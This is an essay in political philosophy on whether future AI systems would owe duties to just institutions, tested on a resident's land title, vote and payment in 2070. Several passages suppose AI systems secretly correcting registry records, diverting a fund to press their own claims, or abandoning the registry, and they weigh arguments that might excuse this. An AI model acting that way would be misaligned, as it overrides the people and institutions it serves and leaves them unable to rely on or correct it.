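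Waldron gives several reasons for having only one organization. Rival enforcers tend to fight, and their battles are better organized than quarrels between individuals. People are also readier to do their share against a large problem like poverty when a single body can assure them that others are doing theirs. Some choices, such as which side of the road to drive on, only need to be settled. The parts of an economic system also have to fit together, because nobody can tell whether a tax is just without knowing what the welfare system does.

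Because people need a single scheme, they have a reason to support whichever one stands out. Waldron calls this salience. A state that dominates its territory unchallenged is usually salient already. If organizations are competing, the stronger or more popular one may be salient. Popular support here works more like a nomination than a promise, so a majority can single out an institution for everyone, including dissenters and foreigners. Waldron thinks it may even be enough that everyone knows which institution most people would choose, much as a surgeon can operate on an unconscious patient who would have agreed.

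This test helps Ana in one way. Suppose an AI developer sets up a second payment fund in 2070 with a different but equally fair formula. If residents and courts still rely on the old fund, the old fund is the salient one, and an insider can't switch to the new one merely because it's equally just.

But the test also gives weight to power. A system strong enough to install its own registry and make everyone use it could make that registry salient. Ana's title might survive the change, but salience alone wouldn't protect it. *Obey the Just States?*, a set of notes for a Pomona College philosophy course, describes a similar tension over secession. If California wanted to leave the United States, the duty to comply would count against secession, but the legitimacy test would count in favor of it if enough people withdrew their support.

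### The reply to the Montana case

Waldron objects to the bill from Montana by distinguishing between an institution that operates justly and one that does something justice requires. The Institute spends its dues fairly, but Simmons never shows that justice requires anyone to give philosophers this extra help. So a philosopher can accept that the Institute is well run and that helping philosophers is nice, and still refuse to pay without doing anything wrong.

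Waldron then supposes instead that the group in Montana helps homeless people, who are entitled as a matter of justice to more than the state gives them. If the group is effective and nobody else is dealing with the problem, he thinks we may well be bound to send it a check for the amount it sets. He admits that this is uncomfortable, but he wonders how much of the discomfort comes from our bad faith about justice. He finds Rawls's comparison of justice in institutions to truth in theories misleading, because nobody has to propose a theory, whereas people do have to pursue justice, and to set up institutions if they can't pursue it without them.

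He doesn't discuss the reservation in Gary, which is the harder case because it is more like a state. Under his tests, some of the Institute's rules would probably bind people there and others would not. People who live side by side need common rules about violence and property, so an Institute that enforced such rules without a rival would have a claim on everyone there, including those born there. But justice doesn't require a ban on discussing Merleau-Ponty.

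Ana's three entitlements don't do equally well under the same test. Neighbors need some public way to settle who owns which plot, so the registry serves a purpose that justice requires. Her vote also does well, since Waldron notes that most of us think an institution is just only if it settles disagreements by some form of voting among the people subject to it. Her claim to the payment is less secure. If the payment gives residents a fair share of what the economy produces, justice may require it. If the legislature agreed to it in 2035 mainly to secure political peace, it looks more like the Institute's benefits. Ana could reply that residents chose the fund through a just procedure, and that insiders have to accept the results of such a procedure even when justice didn't demand them. That seems right, but it gives systems that aren't insiders less reason to honor the payment.

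Tunick would narrow the duty further, to laws whose breach would tend to promote violence and disorder. He imagines a New Zealander visiting the US state of Georgia when its law forbade consensual gay sex. Georgia would not have fallen into anarchy if nobody had enforced that law, and Tunick thinks the visitor had only a prudential reason to obey it. On this version of the duty, land titles would probably remain protected, but the payment might not be if AI systems in 2070 could keep order without it.

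### Who draws the range

Simmons has a natural reply, stated clearly in the notes from Pomona College. The principle of one person, one vote covers only citizens, and states decide who the citizens are. So a state writes a principle with a limited range, announces that it will administer it, and tells everyone within that range to comply. That seems to be what the Institute did with philosophers. The legislature and the firms likewise decided that the 2035 settlement would cover "every resident" and nobody else.

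Waldron's best answer is that the risk of conflict determines which people need a shared institution, even before any state exists. In a later paper, *The Principle of Proximity* (2011), he argues that people should form political communities with those who are physically close to them, particularly those they would otherwise be likely to fight. He offers this as an alternative to communities based on a shared culture, language, religion or ethnicity.

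Simmons doubts that nearness can determine whether an institution applies to someone. Luo (2018) reports in *Political obligation as a moral necessity* that Simmons asks whether someone counts as near at ten miles, at fifty, or on the other side of a river. Luo illustrates the problem with Yanbian, on China's border with North Korea, where many residents speak Korean and do business with North Koreans. They live much closer to North Korea than to the Chinese island province of Hainan, but hardly anyone would say that they have a duty to obey North Korean law.

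Luo answers that jurisdiction matters here, not physical distance. If an American fences off land near the Mexican border and refuses to pay property tax, she wrongs taxpayers in Hawaii but not the Mexican who lives a few miles away. This is plausible, but states create jurisdictions, so the answer seems to bring back the circle. Luo replies that a duty can have a general ground even if an accident decides to whom someone owes it. If I step on your foot by accident, the accident gives you in particular the standing to demand an apology, but it isn't the reason people shouldn't hurt one another. Similarly, people need law to live together without wronging one another, and where they are born decides which law applies to them.

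The political theorist David Miller argues that accounts like Waldron's tacitly rely on a prior idea of a people, the kind of political identity they were meant to replace, at least when they are used to explain why a people has a right to govern itself.

Luo's defense is strongest where the exact position of a border doesn't matter much, as with which side of the road people drive on. If Ana had been born across the border, another registry would have recorded her land, and she would have had no complaint. The defense is much weaker if the border leaves someone outside every just institution, because she can fairly ask why the accidental position of the border should settle her claims.

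### Where AI systems would stand

Waldron wrote about people, but his definitions can also sort AI systems by whether they have claims and whether they do an institution's work. A system's power doesn't make it an insider, just as the hacker's skill doesn't make her a New Zealander.

A system that plans power lines in 2070 and has no property or interests of its own is an outsider, because it has no claims for an institution to do justice to. Of the three demands, only P3 binds it. It must not forge a transfer of Ana's plot, mislead the registry or bribe its staff. It also must not build on the plot and leave the record untouched, because Waldron's reason for P3 is that interference leaves people with less than they are entitled to, and Ana would be left with less either way. One could argue that the system is partly an insider, though this would not change the result for Ana. Waldron's formal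 definition mentions people's conduct as well as their claims and interests, and a rule against trespass governs the conduct of anything that can trespass.

P3 has a weak point, though. Suppose the power-line system notices that the registry has wrongly recorded two meters of Ana's land as her neighbor's. It could correct the entry without anyone finding out. The division of land would be more just, and the registry would work as well as before, so it's hard to see what bad consequence P3 would prevent. Tunick raises this kind of problem against Waldron. If interference is wrong only because of its results, harmless interference needs a separate argument, perhaps that everyone should follow a general rule against it, and that view has familiar difficulties. Ana may be glad of the correction, but if systems may alter records whenever they are confident, her title depends on their judgment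 rather than the registry's.

The system that runs the registry, by contrast, acts as an official, because it does the institution's work. Waldron mentions officials only briefly, with "Administer P1 impartially" as an example of a principle addressed to them. Since the system never sought the role, its duty would have to come from the work itself. It has no share of the land to claim under P1, but whether residents receive what P1 gives them depends on what it does.

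Gabriel (2021) gives some support for this in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI increasingly shapes what Rawls called the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions and how they work together, and that Rawls's principles of justice therefore apply to AI deployed there. Such systems have to be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. This might mean only that the people who deploy the systems have to meet these standards. In that case Ana has a complaint against the operators, which would help her only while they can still control the registry.

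An official can also do damage by failing to act. Tunick notes that people could disagree about whether French officials obstructed justice by merely withholding information from the New Zealand police. A foreign government may have no general duty to help. But if the registry system stopped working without warning, nobody could sell land or prove a title, and the effect would be much the same as sabotage. If the system has any duty under P3, that duty plausibly forbids it to abandon the registry before someone else can take over.

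Suppose that by 2070 the law allows some AI systems to own property, and one of them owns the plot next to Ana's. If the system has a genuine claim to the plot, the registry exists partly to do justice to that claim, so the system is an insider. Under P1 it may take no more land than its own. Under P2 it has to accept the registry's ruling on the boundary, even if its own measurements are better. In return, Ana has to accept rulings in its favor. If the system also ran the registry, it would be judging its own case, so the requirement of impartiality would give it a reason to pass the dispute to another official.

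Waldron's underlying concern with conflict is a better guide in such cases than physical distance. The system might run on servers in another country while its tractors work the field beside Ana's and draw on the same water. The owner of the tractors competes with Ana for water wherever the servers are, so they need a common way to settle how much each gets.

An insider's position is the most demanding of the three. P3 usually requires only restraint, but an insider may also have to pay taxes toward Ana's $20,000 a year. Klosko points out that Waldron doesn't discuss costs. If the duty has a cost limit, a system could perhaps be excused from a very heavy tax, but it would have a harder time showing that leaving the registry alone was too burdensome.

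### Outsiders with just claims

In footnote 30, Waldron considers outsiders who have a just complaint about being left out. Suppose a rich country has a principle, P1, for dividing wealth among its own residents. A Bangladeshi interferes with it to promote a wider principle, P1\*, which would deal justly with his claims as well as theirs. Waldron suggests there may be no moral basis for condemning him. The residents can't object, because under P1 they have claims of justice only against one another, not against someone whose interests the principle ignores.

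AI systems could be in the Bangladeshi's position if they had interests that matter morally and the settlement gave them nothing. If ten million AI systems had claims as good as those of the ten million residents, an equal division of the fund would give each resident and each system $10,000. By the footnote's reasoning, a system that interfered with the fund to bring about that division might do nothing wrong, and Ana would lose half her payment.

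The exception is limited. P3 still forbids interference that doesn't improve the prospects of the wider principle, so a system that drained the fund to buy itself more hardware would be no better than the playboy. The wider principle must also be just to the existing insiders. Waldron's argument wouldn't support a scheme that took everything from the residents and gave it to the systems, because that would be another narrow principle.

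The exception is also limited to outsiders who have something at stake themselves. Waldron says that P3 certainly applies to people such as the French, who on his assumption would gain nothing from a wider principle. The power-line system, which has no claims, therefore couldn't use the exception on its own behalf. It is less clear whether the exception covers a system that works for poor people abroad and interferes with the fund to press their case. Those people do have claims, but Waldron doesn't say whether someone else may act on them.

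A system would also have to be right that it has claims of justice, and people may still disagree about that in 2070. A system that would gain from a particular answer is not in a good position to judge the question alone.

In *Political obligations in a sea of tyranny and crushing poverty*, Maltais goes further than Waldron's footnote, arguing that a natural duty can justify political obligations among a state's members only if their community makes some meaningful effort to secure the essential goods of political order for needy outsiders. If he is right, ignoring outsiders weakens the duties of insiders too. The system that owns the plot next to Ana's could then say it has no duty to defer to a registry whose community does nothing for people, or perhaps AI systems, outside it.

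So Ana has her own reason to want the settlement to be open to new claimants. If the 2035 legislature had included a fair procedure for hearing them, a system that believed it had a just claim could press for a wider principle without interfering with her payment. A system that interfered with the fund instead would be much harder to excuse.

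## Whether everyone must comply, or only enough agents

Even if the registry of 2070 passes all of Waldron's tests and gives new claimants a fair hearing, one of the AI systems that run it could still ask why it has to follow every rule. Rawls and Waldron argue that people need just institutions and that these institutions need compliance. But institutions can survive a good deal of non-compliance, so it is unclear how much a duty to support them demands of any one agent.

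### The threshold objection

Plato's *Crito* contains an early version of the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Socrates refused to escape from prison, partly because he doubted that a city could survive if private individuals nullified its courts' verdicts. He may have been right about what would happen if many people did so, but Athens could surely have survived his escape alone.

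Fabian Wendt (2025), in *The Practice Account of Political Authority*, uses this point against most natural duty theories. On these theories, a state has authority over people because they can't do what justice requires without submitting to it. Wendt argues that a state needs authority over at most a critical number of people. Once enough people obey, the rest can do their duty well enough by not disrupting the state's work and by following the law whenever they think it appropriate. He cites earlier arguments by Allen Buchanan (2002) and by Simmons, in his half of Wellman and Simmons's *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (2005).

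Wendt then doubts that a state needs authority over anyone. It needs people to do what the law says, and they may do that because they fear punishment, are lazy, or agree with the particular law, without thinking that the law can give them new duties.

A system could transfer Ana's plot to a better farmer and leave a million other records in the registry alone. The registry would be about as just as before. If the system's duty is only to help keep the registry just, it has arguably done its duty even though Ana has lost her land.

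The objection is to Rawls's reason for a duty to comply with just institutions. He thought people need assurance that others will do their part, but they can have that assurance even if a few people don't. So a defender of Rawls can't answer the objection just by pointing out that he described a duty to comply with these institutions, not merely to keep them going.

### Renzo's lifeboat

Massimo Renzo's *State Legitimacy and Self-Defence* (2011) starts from the duty not to harm others, which even libertarians accept. Renzo imagines twenty people in a lifeboat who can reach land only if all of them row. Five refuse because they wrongly believe that the current will carry the boat ashore in time. Without these five, the boat would be light enough for the other fifteen to row. So the five endanger the fifteen without meaning to, and Renzo thinks the fifteen may force them to row.

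Renzo argues that neighbors without a common law endanger one another even when they mean well, because they disagree about facts and about what justice requires, and may apply even a shared principle differently. Two people who both believe in private property can disagree about whether owners may leave land to their children, and each may then violate what the other sincerely takes to be his rights. Someone who refuses to submit to a common law therefore threatens the people around him. *On Renzo's Attempt to Ground State Legitimacy in a Right to Self-Defense* objects that this argument needs two different meanings of "unjust threat", one to justify coercion and another to cover people who merely stay outside the state.

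Unlike the lifeboat, which needs every rower, a state can function without every citizen's compliance. Renzo replies by distinguishing people who break the law from "independents", who are not subject to it at all. A state can tolerate some lawbreakers, but if independents lived among its citizens, nobody could rely on them to follow the common rules, because they would always act on their own fallible judgment of the case.

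This reply has some force in the registry case. Suppose Ana wants to borrow against her land. A lender needs to know that the record will hold, and can't know this if the system honors titles only after reviewing each one on its merits. The lender should prefer a system that treats the record as settled, even if the two systems have behaved identically for thirty years.

Renzo concedes, though, that a hundred or fewer independents might do very little damage. If a state can function with N people outside its authority, he says, it has no right to subject them to it. If a larger number, W, want to stay outside, the state may subject only W − N of them and should choose them by a fair procedure. If the lifeboat needed only eighteen rowers, the fifteen could demand the work of three from the five who refused. The fifteen could draw lots to choose the three, or have each of the five do three-fifths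 of a rower's work.

Renzo accepts this because he thinks a theory of authority only has to cover those whose submission the state needs, and that subjecting anyone else would be wrong. But Ana could lose her protection if the system that handles her title is one of the N whose submission the state doesn't need.

An exempt system would still probably wrong Ana if it erased her title after she had relied on it for thirty-five years. Renzo holds that independents must not harm people who have planned their lives around the law, so an independent has a duty to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else. But the wrong to Ana would lie in disappointing her reliance, and a resident who bought land last week would have a weaker complaint.

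### Wellman's duty of rescue

In *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, Christopher Heath Wellman defends the state as a rescuer. He thinks states provide vital benefits that nobody could get without them, and impose only reasonable burdens on their subjects. Without a state, people would lack common rules, criminals would have little to fear, and victims would have to punish wrongdoers themselves. If Jane punished Jennifer for a crime Jennifer believed she hadn't committed, Jennifer's friends might retaliate against Jane, and Jane's friends would see this as a new crime.

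Wellman compares this danger to a medical emergency. If Amy will die unless she reaches a hospital quickly, and only Cathy's car can get her there, Beth may take the car without permission. In *Doing One's Fair Share* (2005), he adds that Cathy has a duty to lend it. Klosko (2003), in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, recounts a version in which three women each own part of a bus, and a mechanic may take the parts to build one that will carry everyone to safety.

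Cathy's duty is clear because no other car will do. If a million people each had a spare part and the bus needed only nine hundred thousand of them, any one owner could keep hers without endangering anyone. Wellman recognizes that one person can likewise disobey the law without endangering anyone, so he adds a principle of fairness. People can escape lawlessness only if most of them give up the freedom to decide for themselves how to help. Someone who keeps that freedom while relying on others to give it up treats them unfairly, even if he does no damage. Everyone owes everyone else this rescue from lawlessness, and obeying the law is each person's fair share of it.

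Wellman's fair share is a share of a duty to people in danger, so an AI system that receives nothing from Ana could still owe it to her. By contrast, the duty under Klosko's principle of fair play may lapse once AI systems no longer need anything from human society.

Wendt also has an answer to Wellman. If the state needs only compliance, and never needed authority over anyone, then nobody is unfairly excused from its authority. Wellman could reply that complying is itself a burden, and that people who don't comply leave it to others. This seems right, but it shows only that everyone should do a share of the work, not that the registry may decide what each share is.

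Another problem is that rescue and fairness can conflict. Suppose the payment fund could divert Ana's $20,000 to people starving abroad without endangering law and order at home. The duty of rescue seems to favor diverting the money, while fairness to those who keep the rules counts against it. If rescue takes priority, Ana loses her payment. If fairness takes priority, the theory rests mostly on fairness, and the appeal to rescue adds little.

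Wellman also needs the burden of obedience to be reasonable, since duties of rescue have a limit. He argues that citizens should subtract the benefits they get from the state from this burden. Klosko objects that this brings back the appeal to the citizen's own benefit, which Wellman had rejected as paternalistic. Wendt reports a further objection from Simmons and Klosko that a citizen gets the benefits whether or not she obeys, so they can't offset the burden of her obeying. The threshold objection relies on the fact that one person's obedience makes almost no difference, and this fact therefore undermines Wellman's answer about the burden as well.

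### When 400 administrators decide alike

These arguments assume that people decide separately, which may not be true of AI systems. Suppose a registry has 1,000 administrators and remains just provided that at least 900 of them comply with its rules. If one human administrator defects, 999 still comply and the registry remains just. Up to 100 can defect without making it unjust, so N is 100 on Renzo's account.

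Now suppose that 400 of the administrators are copies of one AI model and all decide alike when given the same question. If the model defects, only 600 administrators comply, which is 300 too few, and the registry fails. The model's compliance therefore makes a difference, and its position is close to that of the five passengers in the lifeboat.

The risk to the registry also changes, even if the average rate of defection stays the same. Suppose each of 1,000 humans has a 5 percent chance of defecting in a given year, independently of the others. About 50 will defect, and the chance that more than 100 do is less than one in a billion. If 400 of the 1,000 are instead copies that have a 5 percent chance of defecting together, the average is still 50 defectors a year, but the registry fails about one year in twenty.

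But copies that reason alike don't have to act alike. They could all adopt the rule that copies 1 to 100 are exempt and the other 300 must comply. If every human complied too, exactly 900 administrators would comply. This is Renzo's formula again, with W at 400 and N at 100. So the example doesn't show that every copy has to comply, only that the copies can't safely use the reasoning that tempts a single human, "one defector makes no difference, so I may defect". All 400 would reach the same conclusion.

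A copy might object that it is only one administrator. If the other 399 defect, the registry fails whatever this copy does, and if they comply, the registry is safe. This argument is good only if the copy should treat the others' choices as fixed even though it knows they will match its own, and decision theorists disagree about that. The argument does not work for the model's developer, who chooses for all 400 copies at once, or for the model itself if the copies count as a single agent.

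Shared decisions can also make an institution more dependable. If residents can find out how the model treats titles, they know how all 400 administrators will behave without having to learn the habits of 400 strangers. This would give them the assurance Rawls wanted, as long as the model is reliable.

But the threshold objection applies to rules as well as to agents. All 400 copies could follow every rule of the registry except the one that protects Ana's plot, and the registry would still be just by any ordinary measure. The copies' similarity also counts against this version of the objection, though less decisively. If each copy made one alteration a day that was harmless by itself, together they would make 146,000 a year, enough to harm a registry of a million titles. But this argument wouldn't protect Ana if the copies made an exception for her alone. She needs a duty that doesn't depend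 on what her loss would do to the registry.

### Claims, powers and liabilities

Wendt accepts the threshold objection and thinks that natural duty theories have misidentified the source of the state's authority. In his view, the state has authority because the rules of a practice confer it, and people have a natural duty to respect those rules whether or not the state needs their help.

His argument uses terms from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A claim is a right that someone else has a duty to honor. Ana's claim that her neighbor stay off her land is the same thing as his duty to her to stay off it. A power is the ability to change people's rights and duties. Ana uses a power if she sells the plot, and her neighbor then owes the duty to the buyer instead. To have a liability is to be subject to someone else's power. Her neighbor has one because her sale can change his duties without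 his agreement. The word doesn't imply that he has done wrong or owes money.

Wendt illustrates this with soccer. A coach has the power to substitute a player. The player has a corresponding liability throughout the match, but she has a duty to leave the field only once the coach calls her off. Wendt argues that if coaches are morally entitled to do what they do, her duty is a moral one as well as a rule of the game.

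A state similarly has authority if it has a moral power to impose duties and people have the matching liability. Wendt's argument that some states have this power has five steps:

1. Everyone has a natural right to take part in justifiable practices that secure basic justice and peace. This includes a power to acquire new rights and powers in the ways the rules allow.
2. Everyone has a natural duty to respect that right in others. This includes a liability, because other people's use of these powers can change one's own rights and duties.
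3. The rules of such a practice can give institutions the power to impose duties on all citizens and on everyone in a territory.
4. Where the rules do this, people who take office in accordance with them acquire that power morally as well as legally.
5. Everyone in the territory, and every citizen, therefore has a liability to the institutions' decisions.

In the first step, a practice is a set of rules that a group widely accepts and has internalized, often along with rules for changing the rules. Legal systems are the main example. Peace means a fairly stable absence of violence. Basic justice covers only what hardly anyone disputes, such as respect for people's bodies and personal property, fair ways of settling conflicts, and punishment in proportion to the crime. The practice only has to be good enough given what is feasible at the time, and Wendt deliberately leaves the exact standard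 open.

The second step requires people not to exclude others from an existing practice, but it doesn't require anyone to set one up. It also requires people to accept that others can acquire rights and offices under the practice, and the argument depends mostly on this liability.

The power in the third step is content-independent within moral limits, so a parliament can create a duty to drive on the left or on the right. Wendt doesn't need to claim that states are the only way to secure peace. If private protection companies or religious courts secured it well enough, people would have to respect their rules instead. But not every useful body gains authority over people. Amnesty International promotes justice, but its rules don't give it the power to impose duties on the public, and rules that did would probably not be justifiable.

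The last two steps apply the right and the duty to offices. The argument does not depend on the claim that the state will fail unless everyone obeys, so it is no objection that the state would survive a few defectors. Ana's neighbor has a duty not to steal her tractor, even though the system of private property would survive the theft. Wendt thinks the duty to respect what people acquire under the rules of a just practice is of the same kind.

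### Whether there is such a duty

One objection is that natural duties to do more than leave people alone can demand only so much, as Klosko argued against Rawls, and Wendt's duty doesn't appear to have such a limit. Wendt answers that the duty doesn't cover practices that impose unreasonable burdens, because they aren't justifiable, and that deeply unjust laws create no duty, because they exceed the moral limits of the state's power. He thinks mildly unjust laws do create duties, though other considerations can outweigh them. How much burden is unreasonable therefore depends on the standard of justifiability, which he leaves open. That matters more for conscription than for Ana's title, because honoring her title burdens the systems very little.

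A more basic objection is that no such duty exists. Wendt admits that, unlike the duty to rescue a drowning child, it isn't part of ordinary morality. He calls it a theoretical postulate, and argues that if some states have authority and no other theory can explain that authority, then people must have this duty, the alternative being political anarchism. This argument won't persuade Simmons, who examined the main theories of political obligation and rejected them all. It also gives an AI system little reason to accept the duty if the system doesn't already believe that human states have authority.

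Wendt also argues from interests. Everyone has an important interest in living with basic justice and peace. A practice that provides them can last only if some people take part in it, so at least some people must have a right to take part. If people have equal natural rights, everyone has this right.

This argument shows who holds the right but not whom it binds. Simmons could grant that everyone may take part in a just registry and still ask why this gives the registry a power over each person, when it would work just as well with a power over most.

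For property, at least, there is a good case that everyone must comply. Even if an institution would survive a hundred defectors, one of them could take Ana's land. Her interest is in a title that holds against anyone who might interfere with it, so a right that protects this interest has to bind everyone. The case is weaker for the general power to make laws, because Ana's interest in basic justice doesn't obviously suffer if one distant system ignores a rule about museum subsidies.

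### Rights that bind those who never joined

If Wendt is right, Ana doesn't need to show that any AI system joined the settlement, benefited from it, or makes a difference to its survival. If she bought her plot in 2050 under the registry's rules, she used a power that the practice gave her, and everyone else acquired a duty to respect the result. An AI system built in 2069 has that duty as soon as it exists. Wendt compares this to acquiring unowned things. Following Bas van der Vossen, he says that someone who acquires property triggers a general duty that everyone already had, rather than creating a duty out of nothing.

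On Waldron's account, her payment was less secure than her title. Wendt's account also gives it some protection, because a legislature with authority can impose a duty to pay it, provided the law stays within moral limits. Her vote is a right to take part under the rules, which is close to the right in Wendt's first step.

But the liability applies to Ana too. If the legislature has the power to create the payment, it normally has the power to cut it, and doing so changes Ana's rights. The practice account protects her against a system that ignores the rules, but much less against one that persuades the legislature to change them.

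The account also depends on the practice continuing to exist. If the 400 copies abandoned the registry and it stopped securing basic justice, they would breach their duty by leaving. Once it had collapsed, however, the duty would give them no reason to rebuild it, since it covers only existing practices. To argue that they should rebuild it, Ana would need something like Rawls's duty to help establish just institutions.

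Wendt's argument may also not cover AI systems. He describes natural duties as those that persons have in virtue of their humanity, which on a literal reading leaves AI systems out. One could reply that what matters is the ability to understand and follow the rules. But Wendt also says that a practice gives officials moral power over others only if its rules give everyone a chance to hold office. He thinks today's states meet this condition because their offices are open to law-abiding adult citizens, whereas rules that admitted only white men would fail it.

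If AI systems count as moral equals, a settlement that excludes them from office may also fail that test, which would put the legislature's power over them in doubt. If they don't count as persons at all, a critic can ask why they have the duty. Ana's claims are easiest to defend if AI systems can have duties without an equal right to govern. Many people would accept that about present systems, but Wendt's argument doesn't establish it, because he derives the duty from a right that everyone shares.

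## Kant on respect, property and common law

Wendt described natural duties as ones that people have because they are human, so it is unclear whether an AI system could have any. But Kant thought morality's demands hold for every being that can act on reasons, human or not. His work gives two grounds on which such a being might owe Ana something. One is respect for her as a person, which doesn't depend on any institution. The other is a duty to live under common law with people one can't avoid. He thought property is secure only under such law.

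### Respect and the innate right to freedom

Kant gave the idea of respect its most famous form, the formula of humanity, in *Foundational Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually known in English as the *Groundwork*. The formula, as Formosa puts it in *Dignity and Respect*, is that we must always treat persons as ends in themselves and never as mere means.

Kant allows using people as means but forbids using them as mere means. A man who hires Ana to mend his fence uses her as a means, but she knows what he wants and can refuse. If he tricks her into signing away her land, he uses her as a mere means, because she has no chance to agree to what he is really doing. He wrongs her even if he never promised to be honest with her.

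In *The Science of Right* (1797), Kant gives a similar idea a legal form. He holds that everyone has only one innate right, which is to be free from other people's compulsion as far as this fits with the same freedom for everyone else. People have this right by birth and acquire all others through some act. The innate right includes equality, so nobody may bind others to more than they may bind him to in return. It also makes people their own masters. Someone who disputes an alleged obligation can appeal to this innate freedom, and the person claiming the obligation must then prove it.

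Kant uses an apple to show what our innate right covers. Someone who wrenches an apple out of my hand interferes with me, whoever owns the apple. If I put the apple down and walk away, someone can take it without touching me, and he wrongs me only if the apple is still mine when I'm not holding it. The same goes for land. A construction robot that drags Ana off her plot violates her innate right even if the plot belongs to someone else. If it digs there while she is in town, it doesn't violate that right.

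Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, explains why the innate right depends less on institutions than property does. A person did nothing to acquire her body and can't be separated from it, so she defends it by keeping others off. But even this right is incomplete without courts. Two people can each sincerely believe that the other attacked first, and nobody is entitled to decide between them. An injured person also can't claim damages, because damages consist of property, which nobody securely owns without law.

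### What respect forbids and what it leaves open

Respect also requires things that no court can enforce. Kant discusses these in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the companion to his theory of law, where he holds that nobody may treat another person with contempt. Zhao (2026), in *Self-Respect Is Incomplete Without Respect for Others*, examines three vices that Kant condemns there. Arrogant people demand respect from others but deny it to them. Defamers spread a person's faults behind her back only to damage her reputation, and on Zhao's analysis it does not matter whether the faults are real. People who ridicule someone use her mistakes or pain as entertainment in front of her.

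Suppose the payment fund published a list of residents who had gambled their money away. Even if every entry were accurate, the fund would be defaming them if it only wanted to discredit them and not to warn anyone of a danger. Kant also thinks that a person's good name survives their death. A false accusation made a hundred years from now wrongs me, he says, and anyone who can disprove it may defend me. So a false entry in the registry's archive about Ana's dealings would wrong her even after her death.

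This kind of respect doesn't depend on merit. Zhao draws on Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, which is a good opinion of someone's character or achievements, and recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding what to do. Even if the registry system correctly rates Ana a poor farmer, it owes her recognition respect.

Zhao also argues that respecting oneself includes respecting others, because the dignity someone respects in herself is the same dignity everyone has. A person who has to belittle others to feel important hasn't understood the basis of her own worth. But this argument would give an AI system a reason to respect Ana only if the system had that kind of dignity itself.

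Rawls's natural duties include a similar duty of mutual respect. It requires people to be willing to see situations from others' points of view, and to give reasons when their actions materially affect others' interests. Rawls argues that the parties in the original position would choose this duty because they know they will need one another's esteem to keep their self-respect. Kant's duty isn't based on that need, so it would also protect someone who didn't care what others thought of her.

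On either account, the registry system may not dismiss Ana's boundary complaint unread, and it must explain its ruling to her. In one way, these duties protect her better than a promise would, because she could waive a promise. As Zhao notes, someone who invites others to mistreat her doesn't give them a right to do so. Even if Ana said that her opinions weren't worth hearing, the system would still have to hear them.

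Respect would not protect the payment, though. The fund could answer Ana's objections in a truthful and polite letter and then cut the payment anyway. She could say the fund was using her as a mere means to help other residents, but this complaint, like the complaint that the cut harms her, depends on the money already being hers.

### Kant's argument from property to common law

Kant's theory of property is meant to show how something can belong to a person who isn't holding it. Its main steps are:

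1. It must be possible for people to own things they can use.
2. Anyone who claims a thing as her own claims to put everyone else under a duty to leave it alone, which they would not otherwise have.
3. One person's will can't impose such a duty on everyone.
4. So a claim that someone makes before there is common law is only provisional.
5. People who can't avoid dealing with one another must therefore enter a common legal order, which makes their rights conclusive through laws made in everyone's name.

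Kant supports the first step by imagining a rule that nobody may ever own usable things. People could use these things without infringing one another's freedom, so the rule would restrict freedom without protecting anyone's. He also thinks someone can have as her own another person's performance of an act, such as keeping a contract. Ana's plot is a physical thing, and her payment is a claim to a performance.

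The second step follows from what ownership is. Kant remarks that a man alone on the earth could own nothing, because a right to a thing is a relation to other people who must leave it alone.

The third step is the most disputed. Ripstein defends it against Simmons, who pointed out that people change one another's duties all the time, for example by writing a will, occupying a public tennis court, registering a patent, or buying a rare stamp that others were saving for. Simmons saw little difference between these acts and being the first to claim land. Ripstein replies that wills, public courts and patents already rely on public institutions. The stamp buyer disappoints the other collectors but gives them no new duty, since they already had to leave the stamp alone when someone else owned it. A person who fences off unowned land, by contrast, ends everyone else's freedom to walk on it.

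Ripstein considers the theory that people once agreed to divide up the earth. He answers that such an agreement could bind later generations only if the people who made it already had authority over them. An old agreement therefore can't supply the missing authority, just as the promise made in 2035 can't bind the systems of 2070.

Ripstein has the same doubt about conventions. He says that if property rules were like the rules of a game, they would bind only people who chose to play. This directly challenges Wendt, who could respond by appealing to the natural duty to respect other people's right to take part. But that leaves open why such a right should include a power over others.

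Kant answers that the power has to come from everyone, including the people it binds. If Ana buys her plot under a law made in everyone's name, the law gives her that power in her neighbor's name too. The neighbor doesn't have to have actually consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Kant's original contract is an idea for judging whether a state is legitimate.

Kant thinks that even someone who would rather stay outside the legal order has to enter it, and that others may force him to if they can't avoid dealing with him. This is the source of Waldron's claim that neighbors must settle their conflicts first.

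### Why honest neighbors still need law

Ripstein identifies three defects in life before common law. Each calls for a separate branch of government, and each would remain even if everyone meant well.

The first problem is that claims are one-sided, and a legislature solves it. The second is a lack of assurance. If I keep off your land while you are free to use mine, I let my land serve your purposes. So neither of us has an enforceable duty to hold back until someone guarantees that both will. Rawls also worried about assurance, but he feared that people who distrust one another will stop cooperating. Ripstein is concerned with what one person can rightfully demand of another. A man with guard dogs may be able to take what he likes from a neighbor who has none, and the neighbor may be wise to give in, but that doesn't determine what rights either of them has.

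An executive provides the assurance, mainly by making good any losses. Ripstein compares this to being late for an appointment. Someone who misses a noon appointment still has to turn up at 12:15, because being late doesn't cancel the obligation. Likewise, a thief doesn't become the owner of what he steals. If the registry system deleted Ana's title without legal authority, she would still own the plot, and a court could order the system to restore the entry.

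The third defect is that general rules don't settle how they apply to particular cases. Two neighbors can agree that Ana owns a field and honestly disagree about where it ends. Neither has to give way to the other's judgment, so they need a court whose decision both have to accept. For Ripstein, the highest court's decision is final because the court has public authority to decide for everyone, even though it can make mistakes.

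This is a reason to think people would still need law in 2070, however accurate and honest systems became. A system might measure Ana's boundary to the millimeter, but its result would have no more authority over her neighbor than a good surveyor's opinion. The result would bind him only if the law gave the system an office.

The division between branches matters in 2070 too, because AI systems work in more than one of them. Ripstein argues that if officials can change the rules to fit the case in front of them, they rule by force, not law. If the registry system rewrote the rule on abandoned land to take Ana's plot for a power line, its decision would be one agent's choice, and no one would have a duty to defer to it. But the system could enforce a general rule that the legislature had passed, even if Ana disliked it.

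### How much a provisional right is worth

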